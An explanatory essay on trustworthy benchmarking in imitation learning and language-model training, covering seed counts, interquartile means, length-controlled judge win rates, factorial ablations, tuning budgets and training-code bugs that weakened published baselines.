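Better offline measures may help. According to Cowling, *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that error predicts success better when it is measured only on the critical parts of a task, and *RACE* (2026) proposes a score for choosing checkpoints without any trials. But any score computed only on states from successful demonstrations will have trouble detecting a robot that never starts.

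### What can a few seeds show?

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs and reported the median across games. Even 100 runs were not enough to make the median precise. An algorithm compared with itself, using 100 runs on each side, could still show a difference of 20%.

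They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all the tasks, discards the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with two tasks and four runs on each:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

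Method A has the higher mean only because of one extraordinary run. Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the runs within each task. Hundal and colleagues did this for their five versions of PPO.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when an experiment has very few seeds. With three runs on one task, all three fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time. Every resampled average then lies on that side too, so the interval must miss the median. Pooling many tasks reduces the problem, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were still too narrow with three runs per game and became reliable at about ten. For a single task, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which several kinds of 95% interval missed the true mean with 10 runs, and bootstrap intervals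 became accurate with about 20.

The interquartile mean also suits 26 games better than the handful of robots in most imitation papers. With five robots and five seeds on each, it discards the six lowest of 25 scores, so it would drop all five scores from a robot on which a method failed completely. Since adversarial imitation can do well on four robots and fail on the humanoid, a paper that uses this average should also report the scores for each task. More seeds help only if changing the seed changes the run, which it did not in some of Li's experiments.

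### When the judge prefers longer answers

The judge model is another source of error in language-model comparisons. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the judge's preference for long answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

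Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. If $m$ is the tested model and $b$ the baseline, the probability that $m$ wins on question $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta_{\text{length}}/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the question's difficulty. After fitting the formula, the program sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. If the model and question terms are both zero, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate is 65% and the corrected one is 50%.

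With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The correction also changed the leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Answer length | Raw win rate | Corrected | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, trained with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
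| Contextual AI's Mistral, trained with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |

The Snorkel model led GPT-4 by 19 points before the correction and trailed it slightly afterwards. Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops in rank among open models trained with RLHF, which would make sense if their developers had optimized for the judge's preferences. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence for the correction, though the voters may share some of the judge's preferences.

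The correction does not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths. That difference is almost as large as the lead over DPO that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO on the same benchmark. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues' study as still extremely wordy despite their high corrected scores.

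The length correction estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. If a training method improves answers by adding details that users need, the correction may take away some credit the method deserves. Reporting win rates with and without the correction, along with the average length, lets readers see how much the result depends on whether the correction is applied.

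Changing the judge can change the gap between two models' scores even when their order stays the same. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. But Mistral Large led the June 2023 GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 11.2 when Mistral Large judged itself. The agreement on order is only slightly reassuring for comparisons of DPO variants, whose scores are often much closer together than these models' are.

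### Is peak performance what users want?

Reporting the best result is reasonable when the user can measure success reliably and has the resources to run the same search, as with mathematics problems with checkable answers or robots with a good simulator. A company may train 50 policies and deploy only the best, so an average over settings describes many policies that nobody would use. Even then, the right number to report is the chosen policy's score on fresh trials, because the score used to select it is partly due to luck.

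Users with smaller budgets may need a different method. Suppose method A's scores across settings have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, while method B's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12:

| Tries | 1 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, A | 60.0 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| Expected best score, B | 50.0 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 72.4 |

A is the better choice for up to about eight tries, and B is better for more. A paper that reports only the best of 20 tries would lead a reader who can run only five to choose B, so a curve of score against tuning budget is more useful than the score at any single budget. People who will not tune at all need the score from the published defaults or from settings chosen on other tasks.

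A user who has demonstrations but no reward needs to know how well a method performs when its settings are chosen using a measure such as state divergence. The peak score under the true reward is still useful to researchers because it shows whether a method can work at all and whether a better selection rule would be worth developing. An operator who has to train a new policy for every robot and cannot discard the failures most needs to know how often a run falls below an acceptable level, which neither the peak nor the interquartile mean shows.

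## What benchmarking practice would make comparisons trustworthy?

A typical claim is "our adversarial method beats GAIL on Hopper and Walker2d" (Walker2d is the simulated two-legged walker). Eimer and colleagues list such hypotheses among the common pitfalls of experimental work because they do not specify where, how or why the method works. The claim could mean that one program outscores another, which matters to people choosing software. It could also mean that a new idea improves on GAIL's, and testing that requires removing every other difference between the programs.

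The claim also needs a measure on which a new method could improve on GAIL. In the 2022 benchmark by Gleave and colleagues, GAIL scored 2,671 on Hopper, where the expert scored 2,631, and 2,643 on Walker, where the expert scored 2,673. A new method can hardly beat those scores on final return, but it could learn from less data. A testable version of the claim is that a new reward formula gives a higher return than GAIL's when both are given one demonstration and a million steps of practice.

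Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should specify more precisely how a benchmark maps to the underlying mathematics. For Hopper, that would include stating whether a fall leads to an absorbing state, whether the time limit counts as an ending, and what the discount factor is.

### What each step removes and what it costs

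Both methods should share one optimizer, one data pipeline and one version of the simulator. This removes differences like those between the three public versions of TRPO, whose HalfCheetah scores ranged from 205 to 1,939. The main drawback is the programming time, though rewriting the baseline can also introduce a bug. Replaying recorded data through the old and new programs can reveal such bugs with little effort. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LocoMuJoCo* for tasks they had rebuilt from two other robotics frameworks, and every observation, reward and episode ending matched up to rounding error. For GAIL, the same data and network weights should give the same discriminator loss and rewards in both programs.

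The baseline should also get every trick the new method uses, such as a gradient penalty. Otherwise readers will credit the new idea with gains that came from the trick. Adding a trick to both methods is not enough if it helps one more than the other, as when DAIL beat GAIL under three treatments of the discriminator and lost under two others. A factorial ablation, which runs every combination of the choices, reveals such interactions. Each on-off choice doubles the number of versions to run, so three choices give eight.

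Each run counts towards several comparisons, however. With ten seeds per version, 40 runs have the new idea and 40 do not. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the idea's average effect is

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{40}}\approx0.22s$$

which is half the error from comparing ten runs with ten. The interaction between the idea and a trick has a standard error of 0.45*s*. An experiment can therefore be large enough to detect the idea's average effect and still miss an interaction of the same size.

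Fixed-length episodes remove episode-length bias and keep the ending from revealing the goal, but they waste steps after a fall. If a task has to end on success, every method should learn a reward for the absorbing state. A constant-reward control shows how much of the score an agent can get without learning from the expert, and it takes only one extra set of runs.

Small diagnostic tasks catch coding faults that could otherwise be mistaken for properties of a method. Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to software unit tests. In their RiskyPath task, the agent can reach a goal safely in two steps or try a shortcut that has a 50% chance of a −100 reward. Maximum entropy IRL, an older algorithm, does badly because it assumes the expert can control chance events, while a later version without that assumption does well.

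The suite also exposed a bug in a preference-learning program, which compared only clips of equal length and so ignored early endings. On the two early-ending tasks, the program kept its random initial reward throughout training. But a failed test does not always indicate a bug. In InitShift, the learner starts where it can reach only states the expert never visited, so demonstrations cannot show it what to do.

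Equal tuning budgets prevent a longer search from looking like a better idea. Eimer and colleagues add that the search should cover each method's existing default values. This makes tuning the baseline as expensive as tuning the new method. The trials can then also provide a curve of score against budget without further training. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted scores of $n$ settings, the expected best of $k$ settings picked at random is

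$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,x_{(i)}$$

If four settings score 40, 50, 60 and 90, the expected best score is 60 after trying one setting, 73 after two and 90 after all four. A curve of these values is slightly optimistic if each setting ran only once, because the same run is used both to choose the best setting and to report its score.

Researchers should first check that different seeds produce different network weights after a few updates. This check takes minutes and would have revealed the fault in Li's framework, where supposedly independent runs were copies of one another. The final scores should then come from new seeds and include intervals.

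Varying the data and the model is the most expensive step. Testing on human demonstrations shows whether a method relies on regularities in the behaviour of trained agents, but somebody has to record the demonstrations. For language models, testing a second size and a second model family helps catch rankings that hold for only one, but can more than double the cost.

Releasing the configuration files takes very little effort and lets other people look for confounders that the researchers missed. Only replication by another team, in its own code, can reveal a fault in the shared program.

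### Seven hundred runs for one claim

Suppose the new method differs from GAIL in its reward formula, a gradient penalty and normalized discriminator inputs. Only the formula is the claimed idea. A full test on the two robots, with fixed-length episodes unless stated otherwise, needs these runs:

| Purpose | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tune every version | 8 versions × 2 robots × 20 settings | 320 |
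| Score the chosen settings on new seeds | 8 versions × 2 robots × 10 seeds | 160 |
| Tune and score behavioural cloning | 2 robots × (20 settings + 10 seeds) | 60 |
| Constant reward | 2 robots × 10 seeds | 20 |
| Constant reward, episodes ending at a fall | 2 robots × 10 seeds | 20 |
| Both formulas, episodes ending at a fall, absorbing state on and off | 2 × 2 × 2 robots × 10 seeds | 80 |
| Both formulas, settings chosen without the true reward | 2 × 2 robots × 10 seeds | 40 |
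| Total | | 700 |

The last two sets of runs use each formula's best version. The runs whose episodes end when the agent falls reuse settings tuned on fixed-length episodes, so they can reveal episode-length bias but are not a second fair comparison of the formulas. To choose settings without the true reward, the researchers can compute state divergence for the agents they have already trained, so only the runs with the final seeds require new training.

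A typical results table with two methods, two robots and five seeds needs only 20 runs, plus any unreported tuning. A larger design that also varies implementation details can separate several explanations for a new method's advantage. If the new method wins only when episodes end at a fall and there is no absorbing state, episode-length bias is the likely cause. If it wins only with the gradient penalty, the paper has to say so. If it wins only with settings chosen using the true reward, it may not help a user without access to that reward.

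Researchers should start with the runs that need the least compute. Eimer and colleagues suggest ordering benchmark problems from easy to hard, so that bugs appear before the compute-heavy experiments begin. Similarly, the 40 constant-reward runs could show that a task is unsuitable before the researchers start 320 tuning runs.

Three additions would broaden the claim. The first is to run both formulas on Freire and colleagues' ten diagnostic tasks with 15 seeds each, which takes 300 short runs. The second is to compare the formulas on both human and artificial demonstrations with the same tuning, which takes 120 runs. This requires another task, such as opening a door with a robot hand, because Hopper and Walker2d are hard for a person to demonstrate. The third is for another team to repeat the main comparison, which takes 40 runs with the published settings or 120 with the team's own tuning.

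### Do fairer baselines change published conclusions?

The clearest recent case comes from training language models on mathematics. The standard recipe is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, which is behavioural cloning for text, followed by reinforcement learning with checked answers. Several papers proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages and reported that these beat the standard recipe. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of that lead to weak SFT baselines.

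They found two bugs in widely used training code. Programs often split a large batch into pieces, add up the gradients and then update the model. In one memory-saving mode of the library DeepSpeed, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer. The other bug, in the framework OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, which makes a small factorial experiment. These are the average SFT scores on six benchmarks, over three seeds:

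| | Averaging bug | Averaging fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer bug | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 54.0 |

A run in verl, an independent program, scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed-policy methods had run in verl, so the optimizer bug affected only the baselines.

The standard recipe with a correct SFT stage averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The highest reported average among five mixed-policy methods was 53.2. A shortened version of the recipe scored 55.6 with about half the computation of LUFFY, one of the five. With a Llama model, the full recipe scored 43.7 on five benchmarks, while the best competing method scored 21.5.

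Tuning, rather than the bugs, weakened the SFT baseline for SRFT, the strongest rival on Qwen. That baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did, and a different batch size and schedule. Changing these settings raised the baseline from 48.3 to 53.8 and cut SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1. SRFT also kept a lead over the standard recipe on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm that the bugs affected ReLIFT's baseline, because ReLIFT's developers had not released their configuration.

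Equalizing other details has also changed results. In Orsini and colleagues' robot tasks, AIRL's reward overtook GAIL's once both had an absorbing state. ORPO caught up with DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a separate supervised stage. CURL lost its lead to DER when Agarwal and colleagues scored both the same way. So there is strong evidence that baseline quality, episode endings and scoring rules can change which method wins.

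The evidence for other steps is weaker. Human demonstrations changed the ranking of reward formulas on only two tasks, and episode lengths also differed on those tasks. Diagnostic tasks have exposed faults, but nobody has shown that any of those faults reversed a published ranking. Repairing the seeds in Li's study did not change the order of five methods at the one size where all five were rerun. No study has applied a full protocol to a representative sample of reward learning papers, so nobody knows how often conclusions would change. The known cases probably overstate the rate, because a rerun that overturns a result is easier to publish than one that confirms it.

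### What existing tools provide

The *imitation* library comes closest to supporting the GAIL test. Its GAIL and AIRL implementations share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator, and users can switch between seven reinforcement learning optimizers. The seals environments include Hopper and Walker with fixed-length episodes. The 100 runs with episodes ending at a fall would require turning off the library's episode-length check, which its documentation allows for studying this bias. The seven algorithms in the 2022 release do not include PWIL, GMMIL or DPO.

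The library's own scores show why a paper should name exact versions. imitation's *Benchmark Summary* reports ten runs per task, on newer versions of the robots than the 2022 paper used. Here are AIRL's scores from both, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert:

| Robot | 2022 paper | Current summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 |
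| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, the raw score fell from 2,675 to 184, although the scaled score hardly changed. Copying the old number into a new table would make any new method look terrible. The changes on Ant and HalfCheetah are also large enough to matter, but the summary does not identify their cause. The library's maintenance is another concern, because in August 2025 ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 95 open issues and no new code since January.

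LocoMuJoCo provides recordings of human movement mapped onto simulated humanoid robots, which Hopper and Walker2d lack. Users can choose when episodes end, and can turn off early termination entirely. LocoMuJoCo also measures how closely a robot follows the recorded movement, so a robot cannot score well just by staying upright.

The published comparison of algorithms in LocoMuJoCo is less useful. On a humanoid robot, GAIL's median error in joint position was about 1.8 times that of PPO trained to track the recording. Both methods used the same hyperparameter file, without separate tuning. Unlike GAIL's reward, the tracking reward also directly favors staying close to the recording at every step, which is nearly what the errors measure. The result is good evidence that tracking works with these settings, but weak evidence about how well a tuned GAIL would do.

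*X-IL* (Jia, Donat and colleagues, 2025) provides interchangeable components for robot policies that learn directly from demonstrations. It matches the sizes of three kinds of sequence model and, on one benchmark, scores the last checkpoint, which avoids the luck involved in picking the best one. It includes no adversarial imitation or IRL, so it cannot test the claim about GAIL.

Eimer and colleagues' guidelines, from the COSEAL research network on algorithm selection and configuration, give general rules for budgets, ablations and documentation. They also distinguish three kinds of reproducibility: the same code gives the same result, a new implementation gives a similar result, or a different experiment supports the same conclusion. The guidelines do not cover problems specific to reward learning, such as episode endings or tuning without a true reward.

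### Can a shared program mislead everyone?

One objection to standardization is that a popular codebase can spread a single bug through a whole field. For example, the optimizer bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected at least three frameworks built on it. Running more seeds would only have made the wrong baseline look more precise. Limozin and colleagues could use verl to test their repairs because it does not use DeepSpeed.

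The same case is also a reason to run every method in a study with one program. The bug distorted the comparisons because only the baselines had it. If both methods had used the faulty code, both would probably have performed worse, though not necessarily equally. The best compromise is to run the full design in one program and repeat the main comparison in an independent one.

A shared program can also favour one family of methods. For example, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank could not get GMMIL to work with SAC. In such cases, each method should also be run with the optimizer it was designed for. If the ranking depends on the optimizer, the paper should report both results.

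### Are the details part of the algorithm?

Some implementation details are part of the idea being tested. GMMIL has no trained discriminator, so a discriminator penalty would make no sense for it. Mixed-policy methods are proposed as single-stage replacements for the standard recipe, so adding a separate SFT stage would change what is being tested. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-policy training might help after a proper SFT stage, which none of the papers had tried.

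This is a good reason to compare complete systems, each with the details its developers recommend. But if a developer credits one component with the gain, the experiment has to vary that component. For example, if a new method's gradient penalty works equally well in GAIL, the penalty is no reason to prefer the method's reward formula. If the formula works only with the penalty, the contribution is the combination, and the factorial experiment will show that.

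### What if a full factorial is too expensive?

Testing every combination of ten on-off choices would require 1,024 versions. Drawing every setting at random, as Orsini and colleagues did, avoids this growth. Researchers could also use a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. For example, if each of three choices is coded as +1 or −1, they can run only the four versions, out of eight, in which the product is +1. In those versions, the setting of the first choice always equals the product of the other two, so researchers cannot separate its effect from their interaction. That would be risky for regularizers and input normalization, which are known to interact.

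Academic groups have enough compute for many of these designs. Li's study took about 235 GPU-hours, and Al-Hafez and colleagues made 715 runs for one experiment on 11 simulated bodies. The objection is much stronger for the largest language models, where developers may be unable to do even a second training run. They can run the factorial experiment on small models and test only the most important versions at full size, but the small-model rankings may not hold at that scale. A single large run can show that the whole system improved, but not which component was responsible.

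### What can a reader check without rerunning anything?

Several of these problems leave traces in a paper or its appendix:

- Compare the baseline's score with earlier results on the same version of the task. A much lower score suggests a faulty set-up.
- Find out whether the researchers ran the baseline in their own program, used separately released code or copied the numbers from another paper.
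- See whether the lead also appears on HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early. A lead found only on Hopper, Walker and Ant may come from the handling of endings.
- Look for the number of settings tried for each method and the score used to choose among them. If a method's best value lies at the edge of its range, a wider search might have helped it.
- Check the baseline's settings against those its inventors recommend. This is enough to notice that Li ran SimPO at about a twentieth of its usual β.
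- Be suspicious of a spread of exactly zero across seeds.
- Compare the gap with its uncertainty. In Gleave and colleagues' results for Hopper, GAIL scored 2,671 ± 27 and AIRL 2,675 ± 24, where the ranges are 95% intervals. The gap is 4 points and its own margin is about $\sqrt{27^2+24^2}\approx36$, so the table does not show which is better.
- Search the released code for how it treats terminal states and time limits. If the paper does not mention them and there is no code, a ranking on tasks with early endings is weak evidence for the new idea.
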